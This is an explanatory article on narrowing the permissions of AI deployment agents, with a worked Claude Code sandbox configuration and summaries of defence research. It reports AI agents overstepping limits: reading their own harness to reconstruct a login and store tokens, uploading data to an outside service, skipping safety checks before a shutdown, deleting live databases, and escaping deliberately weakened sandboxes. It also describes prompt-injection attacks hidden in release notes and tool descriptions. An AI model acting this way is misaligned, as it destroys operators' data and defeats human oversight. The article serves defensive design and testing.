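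According to the documentation, when the agent's own identity doesn't permit an operation, the agent can also ask its user for approval and then perform the operation with the user's credentials. So an agent with no right to delete may still be able to delete something if an engineer who has that right approves the request.

### A year with Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft adopted this design after problems with an earlier one. Mehta's article covers a year of running the agent in production and describes four incidents, none involving an attacker. It is the operator's own account and has no incident rates or comparison group, so it is better evidence of how the earlier controls failed than of how well the new ones work.

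In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired while it was preparing a code change. The agent read the source code of its own harness, reconstructed the sign-in procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk. The harness was supposed to control which credentials the agent received, but it was on a file system that the agent could read. Microsoft then moved model-written code to a separate virtual machine that had no access to the harness or its secrets. Software outside that machine now issues and renews credentials.

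The agent also needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for doing so, so it found an outside company's free text-recognition service and uploaded the image there. This was a test image, but the agent could have done the same with a customer's data. The prompt prohibited sending data out, but the network allowed it. The sandbox now blocks all destinations except approved ones.

During another investigation, the agent found a credential in a customer's code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Single-use handles don't prevent this, because the agent read the credential as ordinary text in a file it was allowed to open. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it, but the filter only catches secrets it recognises.

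In the incident most relevant to a deployment agent, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after completing five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a past case in its memory, where a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down. Its authority was valid, so hiding the credential would not have prevented the shutdown, and a handle for that shutdown would also have been valid. Microsoft required approval for some actions, but the agent shut the machine down by a route that the policy didn't cover.

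Microsoft now lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions, according to Mehta. The product documentation also lists an autonomous mode, in which the agent uses its own identity directly. Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by the operation, the target and the evidence for it. Restarting a test machine that has clearly stopped responding could then go ahead automatically, while a shutdown with two checks missing would wait for a person. Mehta calls this the least settled part of the design.

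Microsoft kept finding gaps after the redesign. One let the agent perform a blocked action through a different execution channel, and another let a tool server expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, without anyone noticing. Microsoft has fixed both, but the first shows why tests should check whether an agent can achieve a forbidden result by any route, not just whether one tool refuses.

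### Checks in the target system

If the system that receives a request checks it, nobody has to find every route to that system. The billing company can start by keeping its test and live systems in separate accounts with its cloud provider. Then even the broadest test token won't work in the live account. If both systems shared an account, scoped tokens would protect the live system only if someone chose the right scope each time.

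Separate accounts would probably not have been enough for PocketOS, because a token for managing live domains would have belonged to the live account. The company also needed to keep that token away from the agent's test work. Crane has accepted this, telling critics the mistake was "having a production key on our computer", according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*.

The deployment agent's role in the live account should not include delete permissions. To release software, the agent has to install a version, check its status and switch back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. It doesn't need to delete storage volumes, and it shouldn't be able to delete old versions, because a rollback depends on them.

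A deployment agent's role is harder to define when its release tools routinely delete things. Chandler reports that the developer Alexey Grigorev let a Claude Code agent run Terraform, which can create and destroy cloud systems. The agent created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to remove them, deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, Grigorev's course platform. AWS restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, which makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone switches the protection off. This works against an agent only if its credentials don't allow it to switch the protection off.

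An agent without the right to delete can still destroy data, for example by overwriting it. It can also do so by releasing faulty code, because the live service runs that code with its own database password. If version 4.2 contains a faulty step that empties a table, releasing it will destroy the data even though the deployment agent has no access to the database. Limiting the agent's credential can't prevent this, so someone has to catch the fault before release.

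When a service does allow a deletion, a delay gives people time to reverse a mistake. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its API deleted immediately, as documented. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's loss that April, an employee explained that the API bypassed the delay. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups.

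Crane had instead called for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as approval by text message. A delay is more convenient for automated releases because nobody has to be available to approve each deletion. But someone has to notice the mistake within 48 hours, and the live service may be down until they do.

If these checks fail, the billing company needs a backup that the agent's credentials can't affect. A copy in the same volume or account may disappear along with the original. The company could keep its backups in a separate account and give the live system a credential that can add files there but not change or remove them.

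The company also has to know that its backups work. Since the DataTalks.Club deletion, Grigorev has kept backups in more places and tested every day that they can be restored. If PocketOS had run such a test using only backups stored outside the volume, it would have learned before the emergency that the newest one was three months old. Making independent copies more often reduces how much data a company can lose. With a working copy every night, PocketOS would have had to reconstruct at most about a day of bookings.

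## What would one deployment agent's permissions look like?

The limits on commands, directories, domains and credentials are easier to judge together in one complete set of permissions. In this invented example, a small online shop has one web service, which runs in a test system and a live system. An agent in Claude Code uses `shipper`, the billing company's invented release program, to release each new version to the test system and then to the live one.

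Before the agent starts, a second developer reviews each change, and a build system turns the accepted code into a finished build. The build system copies the build and its release notes to the agent's machine. It also adds the build's digest, a fingerprint computed from the build's contents, to the deployment service's list of approved builds. The agent can't add to that list.

### What the job needs

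The shop begins with four supervised releases. Claude Code runs in Manual mode with its sandbox on, so a developer has to approve every new host and every command outside the built-in read-only set. The developer writes down each approval. The first two releases are ordinary. In the third, the developer asks the agent to roll back both systems, because four normal releases might not include a rollback. Before the fourth, the developer fills the test system's disk to see what the agent asks for when a release fails.

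A record like this will miss rare tasks unless somebody stages them. It will also include unnecessary actions, so the developer checks whether the release could have succeeded without each one.

During these runs, the developer should answer each prompt with a plain "Yes". "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a lasting rule that may cover more than the command on the screen. In Anthropic's example, approving `npm test` this way saves the rule `npm test *`. A rule saved this way after a test release could easily cover live releases too.

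Under the final list, the agent can read the release notes, check the status of both systems, release to test, request a live release, roll back, and write a report. `shipper` reads the approved build and contacts one host for each system.

### Three tempting entries left out

The developer's notes also contain three requests that would have made a release easier.

Write access to the source code would let the agent skip review. During the second release, for example, a check failed because of a wrong setting, and the agent found the line and offered to correct it. The correction was right, but it would not have been reviewed.

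The agent asked for access to `github.com` to open a discussion linked from a release note. Anybody can write in such a discussion, and an attacker could use the same site to receive stolen files. If the agent needs something from the discussion, the build system can copy it into the notes.

The agent doesn't need permission to delete old versions. When the disk was full, it proposed removing the oldest ones. That would have fixed the problem, but rollbacks need old versions. The deployment service can keep the last ten and remove the rest on a schedule.

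### The directories and domains

The agent has its own Linux machine and its own account, `deploy`. An administrator puts the limits in Claude Code's managed settings, which take priority over user and project settings. According to Anthropic, the managed settings file on Linux is `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json`.

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
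    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["/home"],
      "allowRead": ["/home/deploy/approved", "/home/deploy/work"],
      "allowManagedReadPathsOnly": true,
      "denyWrite": ["/home/deploy/approved"]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": [
        "deploy-test.shop.example:443",
        "deploy-live.shop.example:443"
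      ],
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
    }
  }
}
```

The keys follow Anthropic's *settings reference* as it stood in late November 2026. `enabled` turns the sandbox on, and `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox can't start. Sessions that Anthropic hosts can start anyway, but then they don't enforce the directory and domain rules, which is one reason for the shop to use its own machine.

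Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Claude can do this by default, and Anthropic explains that an allow rule matching the command also approves the retry. Without this setting, the rule that permits `shipper` would therefore also let it run outside the sandbox.

Setting `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` to `false` keeps the permission rules in force for sandboxed commands. `false` has been the default only since version 2.1.324, so setting it explicitly is safer.

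`denyRead` blocks every home directory, and `allowRead` reopens the two directories the job needs: `approved`, which holds the builds and release notes, and `work`, where the agent writes its report. `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` stops other settings files from reopening more. The paths have no trailing slash because versions before 2.1.224 could fail to enforce a block written with one. The rest of the disk stays readable because programs need system files, so the shop mustn't keep secrets there.

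Sandboxed commands can write to the directory where the session starts. The configuration doesn't name this directory, so the shop's launch script always starts the agent in `/home/deploy/work`. If somebody starts it one level higher by mistake, `denyWrite` still blocks writes to the builds. The temporary directory also stays writable. Codex can block writes to its temporary directories, as OpenAI does in a sample profile.

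The domain list names each host in full and allows only port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. `allowManagedDomainsOnly` makes the proxy refuse every other host without prompting and ignore domains added in other settings files.

The model's service isn't on the list because shell commands don't need it. If the shop also runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine, as it should for unattended work, the machine's list must include `api.anthropic.com`. According to Anthropic's *sandbox environments*, an agent that uses an API key doesn't need the two hosts for account sign-in. Shell commands still can't contact the model's service, so a hijacked command can't use it to upload files, as happened in the attack on Cowork.

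### The commands and the credential

The permission rules go in the same managed settings file. "Bash" is Claude Code's name for its shell tool.

| Task | Permission rule | What the credential allows | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the release notes | `Read(~/approved/**)` | No right needed | The agent has to know which version is next and what it changes |
| Check a system | `Bash(shipper status shop *)` | Read the web service's status | The agent compares each system before and after a release |
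| Release to test | `Bash(shipper release shop --env test *)` | Install an approved build | Every version runs in the test system first |
| Release to live | `Bash(shipper release shop --env live *)` | Request the installation of an approved build | A person decides whether and when it goes live |
| Roll back | `Bash(shipper rollback shop *)` | Reinstall the previous version | A faulty version should not stay live while people look for an approver |
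| Write the report | `Edit(~/work/**)` | No right needed | The developers need a record of the release |

The agent runs in `dontAsk` mode, which refuses any call that would otherwise prompt someone for approval. An ask rule for live releases would therefore block all of those releases, so approval has to happen in the deployment service, which is a better place for it anyway.

A command-line option can replace `dontAsk` with another mode for one session, so the administrator uses the managed settings to disable auto mode and the mode that skips prompts. The administrator also makes the managed settings the only settings source of permission rules, and installs no mods, because a mod can approve a call that only `dontAsk` would refuse, even with managed settings in place.

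The administrator also denies Claude's own web tools, `WebFetch` and `WebSearch`, because the sandbox's domain list doesn't limit them.

The command rules are weakest where they use the `*` wildcard. If the agent adds a second `--env` option, `--env live`, to the end of a test release command, the command still matches the test rule. `shipper` should reject repeated options. If it doesn't, the deployment service still holds the live release for approval.

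The agent's credential is two tokens, one for the test system and one for the live system, so the test token does not work on the live system. Both tokens cover only the shop's web service, and neither lets the agent delete anything, change the service's settings, read the customer database or approve a release. They last four hours, a little longer than a full release takes. Claude Code masks the tokens, using settings not shown in the configuration, so shell commands receive only placeholders.

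The same design would work less well in Codex, whose rules mostly control which commands may run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* recommends the approval setting `never` for runs without a user. With that setting, the directory and domain rules would be the main limits on commands inside the sandbox.

### Five requests

#### A normal release

A developer asks for version 4.2. The agent reads the notes, checks the test system and runs `shipper release shop --env test 4.2`. The command matches a permission rule, and the proxy allows the host. The deployment service finds the build's digest on its list and installs the version. After the checks pass, the agent requests the live release, and the service waits for a person to approve it. The deployment service controls whether a release goes ahead on both the test and live systems. The permission rules and the proxy can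 only block a request before it reaches the service.

#### A rollback

An hour after the live release, customers complain that discount codes don't work, and the developer asks the agent to roll back to version 4.1. The permission rules and the proxy let the request through. The deployment service checks that 4.1 was the version running before 4.2, then installs it without a second approval. The service allows only one rollback per release so that a confused agent can't keep reverting the shop to older versions.

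#### A release note with hidden instructions

The notes for version 4.3 include a paragraph in which an outside contributor tells the agent to send its environment variables to `collector.example`. If the model complied, it would probably try `curl`, which no rule allows, so the harness would block the command.

A more careful attacker might tell the agent to use `shipper` instead. If `shipper` has an option for choosing a server, the agent could run `shipper status shop --server collector.example`, and the star in the status rule would match it. The egress proxy would then refuse the connection because the host isn't on its list of allowed hosts. If the proxy also failed, the attacker would receive placeholders instead of tokens.

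#### The agent's own decision to delete a volume

The test system runs out of space again. The agent sees a storage volume that looks unused and tries `shipper volume delete`. No attacker is involved and no instruction tells the agent to delete anything, much as in the PocketOS case. The harness refuses the command because no rule allows it.

If an administrator had carelessly allowed `shipper *`, the request would reach the deployment service, which would refuse it because neither token carries the right to delete. The shop should rely on this refusal more than on the harness's, because rewording the command cannot get around it.

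#### A legitimate need for a new domain

If a new version of `shipper` starts sending builds to `uploads.shop.example`, the egress proxy refuses the connection and the next release fails. The agent finds the host's name in the command's output, includes it in its report and stops. An administrator then checks who runs the host and what else it accepts before adding it to the list of allowed domains.

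The release is late, perhaps by an afternoon. Letting the agent add hosts itself would be quicker, but then the outside contributor could get `collector.example` added by including a plausible reason in their paragraph.

### What the profile still permits

The profile still lets the agent do some harm. Without anyone's approval, it can take down the test system or move the live system back by one version. The rollback is more serious because, if version 4.2 fixed a security flaw, an injected instruction to roll back would reopen it. The deployment service should therefore tell the developers about every rollback and let them mark versions that only a person may roll back.

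The agent can also request a live release at a bad time, such as the first hour of a sale, or make too many requests. A daily request limit and a calendar of periods when releases are blocked prevent most of these problems. Both belong in the deployment service, where the agent can't edit them.

The largest remaining risk is a bad build that somebody approved. The profile cannot stop it, because deploying a bad build takes only commands, paths, hosts and rights that the agent needs to deploy a good one. The shop needs other protections against it.

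#### Human approval

A person approves each live release. If the approver reads the agent's summary, text from the release notes can influence the decision, so the approval page should get the version, the digest, the changes since the current live version, the reviewer's name and the test results from the deployment service and the build system. Even then, an approver is unlikely to notice a fault that the reviewer and the tests both missed, and is more likely to catch a wrong version or a badly timed release.

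#### Staged release and automatic rollback

In a staged release, the deployment service sends only some visitors to the new version at first. Suppose the shop takes 40 orders an hour. The service sends 10 per cent of visitors to version 4.2 for an hour, then 50 per cent for two hours, then everyone. It automatically returns to version 4.1 if two orders fail on the new version during a stage. One failure isn't enough, because a mistyped card number could cause it.

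If version 4.2 breaks the checkout completely, the second customer to try it triggers the rollback. A partial fault is harder to catch. If one order in ten fails, the chance of seeing at least two failures is about 5 per cent in the first stage, when the new version handles only about four orders, and about 92 per cent in the next stage, when it handles about 40.

A small shop therefore learns less from a brief first stage than a large shop does. It can make the stage longer, or run a script that places test orders on the new version. A script can place a hundred orders in the time that customers place four, but it only finds faults in the steps it tries.

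The deployment service should measure the failures and start the rollback without relying on the agent. The agent might misread a log, follow an instruction hidden in an error message, or have finished its session by the time the orders fail.

An automatic rollback restores the program but not any data that version 4.2 has destroyed. The build system can flag any build that changes the database, and the deployment service can hold it until a second person confirms that a recent backup works. A build that slowly corrupts data, or leaks it without causing errors, could still pass every stage.

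### Testing each layer separately

The simplest test is to ask the agent to do something forbidden and see whether it fails, but once one layer refuses the request, the layers behind it go untested. If the harness refuses `curl`, for example, the request never reaches the proxy. To test a later layer, the administrator has to get the request past the earlier ones, using either a spare machine with a looser copy of the profile or a terminal outside the agent.

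| Forbidden action | How to send it | What should refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a spare volume in the test system | Ask the agent | Permission rules |
| Delete the same volume | From an administrator's terminal, with the agent's test token | Deployment service |
| Release to live with `--env live` after the version number | Ask the agent | Permission rules |
| Contact an unlisted host | Ask the agent, on a spare machine where a rule allows `curl` | Egress proxy |
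| Create a file among the approved builds | Ask the agent, on a spare machine where a rule allows `touch` | Sandbox |
| Release a build with one byte changed | From an administrator's terminal, with the agent's test token | Deployment service |
| Roll back twice in the test system | Ask the agent | Deployment service |

The volume should be empty and disposable, in case the test finds a hole. The spare machine should have no real tokens.

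If the model declines a request during a test, the limits go untested, so the tester should look for a refusal from the harness, the proxy or the operating system. Codex has commands that test the limits without involving the model. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools*, describes `codex sandbox`, which runs any chosen command under a named profile. According to OpenAI, `codex execpolicy check` prints the rules that match a given command and the strictest resulting decision. A team that uses Codex can therefore run many of these tests automatically after every change.

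The shop also has to test that permitted actions work, because a profile that blocks everything would pass every check in the table. After trying the forbidden actions, the tester runs a complete release in the test system and then rolls it back. Testing the rollback matters most, because months may pass between real rollbacks.

### Changes that should trigger a review

An update to Claude Code can change what the profile does even if nobody edits it. The new default in version 2.1.324 made the sandbox settings stricter, but a later change could loosen them. The administrator can switch off automatic updates on the agent's machine and run the tests before installing each new version. Testing shouldn't delay an update for long, because updates also fix security flaws.

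A new version of `shipper` needs the same treatment, because the stars in the rules automatically permit any option its developers add, including one that sends output to a file or selects another server. A new model may write its commands in a different order and have them refused, or it may try approaches that the old model never tried.

Changes to the deployment service are easy to miss because they happen on another machine. If its developers extend the install permission to cover another operation, the agent can perform that operation even though its token hasn't changed. Whoever maintains the service's roles should therefore tell the agent's administrator about such changes.

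Someone may also want the agent to deploy a second service, such as the shop's stock system. Adding it to this profile would take a few minutes. Setting up a separate agent with its own tokens takes longer, but then a mistake in a stock release can't affect the web service.

Edits to the settings file are worth reviewing before they take effect, because Claude Code reloads most settings while a session is running, so an edit in the middle of a release changes the agent's limits immediately. Anthropic provides a hook that runs whenever Claude Code detects a changed settings file, and the shop can use it to alert the administrator.

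Finally, someone should review every request that is refused in normal use. With a list this short, a refusal usually means that the profile lacks a permission needed for the job, the agent has made a mistake, or someone has planted instructions in its input.

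## How much harm do narrow permissions prevent?

Testing the shop's profile can show that each limit works, but not how much harm the limits prevent. To measure that, researchers run an agent on the same tasks and attacks with and without a set of limits. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Both matter because limits that block attacks can also keep the agent from doing its ordinary work.

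### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a rule-checking program between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Progent checks the forbid rules before the allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent then gets an error message with the reason for the refusal and a request to continue the user's task some other way.

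A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs new permissions to read emails and post messages. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Forwarding the inbox would also need a new permission, and the request for it, like the legitimate ones, would come from text the agent has just read.

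Progent doesn't try to work out which requests are honest. It checks only whether a proposed update gives the agent more access, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If P is the current set of rules and P′ the proposed one, the solver checks for each tool that

for all arguments v: P′ allows v ⇒ P allows v

If this holds, the update only narrows the agent's access, and Progent applies it automatically. If the solver finds even one call that P′ allows and P doesn't, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. For the shop's agent, restricting test releases to version 4.2 would narrow access, while replacing "test" with "live" in a rule would be an expansion, even though the list wouldn't get longer. Even if injected text corrupts the updates the model writes, the agent's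 access can't grow without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. The AgentDojo benchmark simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, and hides malicious instructions in the data. On it, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. They presented utility in charts and described it as maintained on both benchmarks.

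### Where the reduction comes from

In those main results, Progent approved every request for more access, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0 per cent measures the rules that the model wrote.

Most of the benefit came from the rules written at the start. When Shi and colleagues switched off updates, those rules alone cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent, about 96 per cent of the total reduction. This is encouraging for a deployment agent, because an administrator also fixes its permissions before it reads anything. But Progent's rules cover a single request, while the shop's rules cover everything the agent ever does. The shop's agent could therefore roll back a system when it only had to check its status, which Progent's rules would prevent. A fixed profile would probably block fewer attacks than Progent's initial rules did.

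Denying every expansion of the rules made attacks somewhat rarer than approving every one. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The experiment assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject any malicious address, so real reviewers will probably do worse. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have time to read them.

The conditions on arguments also matter. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defence, in which a model chooses the tools a task needs and removes the rest. With the simpler defence, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks. An agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, but without conditions on the tool's arguments, an attacker can name any recipient. The shop would have the same problem if it could only allow or block `shipper release` as a whole.

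On ASB, most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The model that wrote the rules had no information about which tools to trust. Rules written by hand by people who had that information reduced attack success to zero. Writing rules by hand for every request to an office assistant would be impractical, but a deployment agent needs only a few rules, and its administrator knows which programs are genuine.

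Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on Progent itself. In the first, they told the model to update the rules and allow all tools. In the second, they asked it to permit whatever the attack needed, and in the third, they used a program to search for effective wording. Each raised the attack success rate only slightly, even though Progent was approving every expansion of the rules.

### Rules for commands, files and domains

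*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that closely matches the three limits on a deployment agent. ClawGuard has separate lists of forbidden and permitted entries for commands, file paths and network destinations. If a tool call involves several of these, the strictest verdict applies. For example, a command that reads a private key and sends it to an unknown host fails if either the file or the host is forbidden. Anything on neither list goes to a person for approval.

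Some of the rules are fixed, such as a ban on reading stored credentials. The agent's own model derives the others from the user's request before it calls any tools, and the user can edit them. ClawGuard also removes recognisable secrets from tool calls and results. A model inspects each new skill, which is a packaged set of instructions and scripts for one kind of task.

ClawGuard checks files and domains only when the agent makes a tool call, so it can't limit what a permitted build script does once it is running. Permission rules have the same limitation.

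The researchers ran ClawGuard in OpenClaw with five models and denied every request for approval. Three of the six attack collections, including AgentDojo, put malicious instructions in web pages, emails and files. Without ClawGuard, the highest success rate of these attacks for any model was 6.2 per cent, and none worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. With ClawGuard, every model's rate was below 1 per cent.

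The other three collections tamper with the agent's tools. The table gives the attack success rate for each, averaged over the five models.

| Attack collection | Where the attack is hidden | No defence | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Skill files | 34.3% | 8.3% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools from outside servers | 37.9% | 10.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | Tool descriptions, parameters and responses | 23.4% | 5.4% |

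The averages combine very different results from individual models. On MCPTox, ClawGuard reduced attack success from 66.4 to 16.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 35.6 to 12.8 per cent for GPT-5.4, and from 9.6 per cent to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 also judged whether each attack had worked, including the attacks on itself.

These attacks probably succeed more often because the model treats a tool's description as part of how the tool works, so it is less likely to reject it than an odd sentence in an email. A company can avoid most of them by limiting its deployment agent to tools that its staff have written or reviewed. The shop's agent uses one company program and no outside skills.

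The SkillInject attacks that still worked on GPT-5.4 didn't rely on clearly suspicious tool calls. In one, a skill for reviewing websites told the agent to skip the review for sustainable-energy sites and give them a high score. A similar instruction could make a deployment agent report a failed check as passed. This is another reason for the shop's approval page to take test results from the build system.

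ClawGuard's effect on useful work depended on whether anyone was available to approve requests. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect as the share of the original agent's completion rate that remained.

| Kind of task | No approvals | Up to three approvals per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in software projects | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Shell tasks on an isolated Linux machine | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Using websites | 78.5% | 91.7% |
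| Average | 87.4% | 95.1% |

The shell tasks most resemble releasing software. An unattended deployment agent can't ask for approval, so the relevant loss is about 11 per cent of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. A deployment agent would probably lose less, because its administrator can rehearse a release and correct the list of permissions, while ClawGuard's model had to predict what each new task would need. ClawGuard also increased the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by about 5 per cent.

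Some models guessed better than others. Without approvals, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1 per cent of its original completion rate and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more precise rules. They also tested suspicious skills from a public repository. For skills that try to gain extra permissions, the share of attacks prevented with the weakest model rose from 11 to 66 per cent, so about a third still succeeded.

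The main results are for ClawGuard as a whole, including its secret filter and skill inspection. So they don't show how much the domain rules contributed compared with the file rules, or whether either would have worked nearly as well alone.

### Hiding risky tools

Progent and ClawGuard block a forbidden call after the model has chosen it. Iyer and Babu instead change which tools the model is offered at each step. Each tool has a risk level and a list of facts that must be established before the tool is offered. For example, an agent replying to an email isn't offered the sending tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

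To decide which tool the agent needs next, the software looks for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

number of steps + λ × total risk

The software scores each route by adding the number of steps to λ times the total risk, and it picks the route with the lowest score. A read-only step has a risk of 0, a reversible change has 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action has 4. The company sets λ higher to avoid risk more strongly. Suppose an agent can reach its goal through four read-only steps or one irreversible action. With λ at 0.5, the irreversible action scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the read-only route scores 4, so the software picks the irreversible action. If the required facts are missing, the software then withholds the tool and the task fails. With λ at 2, the irreversible action scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software picks the read-only route.

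Iyer and Babu built a benchmark of 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. They replaced the model with a simple program that follows any injected instruction if the tool required is visible. With all 100 tools visible, every attack worked. A filter that showed only the tools useful for the next step, ignoring risk, reduced the attack success rate to 25 per cent. With risk checks added and the parameter λ set to 2, no attack worked and the program still completed every task. With λ at 0.5, it completed 89 per cent of the tasks.

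They then repeated the last two attack tests with seven real models, and each gave the same result, 25 per cent without the risk checks and zero with them. This uniformity reflects the test's design more than the models' behaviour. The 25 per cent is the share of the 80 attack tasks that contained a dangerous shortcut. Where possible, the researchers also forced each model to choose one of the tools on offer, so it had little chance to refuse. The experiment confirms that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, which is almost true by definition.

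Their test of how the method fails is more informative. When an injected instruction could itself mark the recipient as confirmed, the attack success rate returned to 25 per cent. The shop could use the same method to hide the live release tool until a version has passed its checks in the test system. This would be sound if the deployment service recorded the result, but not if the agent inferred it from a build log, because anyone who could write to the log could unlock the tool.

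### Using more access than a task needs

An agent can also take more access than it needs when no one is attacking it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models for this on 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Every tool could complete the task alone, but three had more access than necessary. In one example, the task is to roll back a live service from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.0. One tool uses the normal release process, and another bypasses the system's controls.

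The researchers made each narrow tool fail on the agent's first call with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The broad tools worked immediately. They counted a violation whenever an agent used a broad tool before it had tried every narrow one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent overall. For most models, the rate was among the highest in tasks involving infrastructure, such as cloud services and software release systems. In those tasks it was 7.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 46.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

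Agents chose broad tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one straight away in 5 tasks, but in 13 after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Timeouts and locked files are routine in deployment, and an agent is more likely to use unnecessary access when a release is already going badly. The PocketOS deletion also began with an unexpected error.

Yang and colleagues prompted the agent to prefer tools with less access, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same permission level before moving up. Violations fell in the three small models they tested, but the instruction had less effect once the narrow tools began to fail, when it was most needed.

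General safety training did not reliably reduce excessive access. Training with AgentAlign, an existing method, reduced the harmfulness score of the small model Ministral-8B from 67.4 to 10.5 on a separate test. But the model's rate of excessive access fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent, and in another small model the rate rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Both models had learned to refuse harmful requests, but this benchmark contained none.

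Training aimed at the problem worked better. It first showed the models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalised them for moving to broad ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent. A smaller Qwen model that reasons before it acts had the lowest rate, 18.9 per cent. Scores on general tests changed little, and the largest loss was about 4 per cent. However, the training tasks and the benchmark used the same pattern of errors, in which each narrow tool worked on the second try. The models may partly have learned that pattern, so the improvement could be smaller with real errors.

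Even after training, Qwen3-8B misused its access in more than a quarter of tasks, so it is simpler to remove the broad tool from a deployment agent than to rely on training.

### A model's tendency to overstep

Anthropic measured a similar tendency in much stronger models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most tasks had no solution inside the sandbox, so a model had to either escape or fail.

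| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These figures show how often each model oversteps when it has the chance. They don't show how well a properly built sandbox works, because Anthropic left the way out open on purpose. The chance of harm in a given run depends on both:

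chance that the model tries × chance that the boundary lets it through

If a boundary stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, Mythos 5 behind it would get out in 0.39 per cent of such scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 with no working boundary would get out in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5 would then be the safer choice, even though it oversteps far more often. The assumed 99 per cent is generous to Mythos 5, since a model that tries more often may also try more ways out, but the comparison shows why a better-behaved model still needs a boundary.

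A low rate also adds up over many runs. If an agent overstepped in 3.1 per cent of impossible tasks, independently each time, it would have about a 47 per cent chance of overstepping at least once in 20 such tasks. Most releases aren't impossible, so a deployment agent would encounter such tasks less often than the models in the test did.

Behaviour in real use could also be worse than the test suggests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A sandbox that hides a credential has the same effect whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

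### One shared agent or several

The case for giving each function its own agent rests mostly on counting paths from inputs to actions, and on incidents such as the Cline breach. Shi and colleagues came close to testing it when they rebuilt the AgentDojo tasks for several agent frameworks. One version had a coordinator and six specialists, including separate agents for email, Slack, banking and travel.

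Without Progent, slightly fewer attacks succeeded against the group of specialists than against the single agents, but the group also completed slightly fewer tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that separation limited the spread of attacks and made coordination harder. That is plausible, but the specialists also ran on different software from the single agents, which could explain a small difference. When Progent's rules were applied to the whole group, they stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded without them.

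Full separation would probably prevent more harm than the experiment suggests. All six specialists worked for the same user and were connected by the coordinator, so an instruction hidden in an email could still reach the banking agent through it. The billing company's support and deployment agents would have separate credentials and no coordinator, so an instruction could not pass between them that way.

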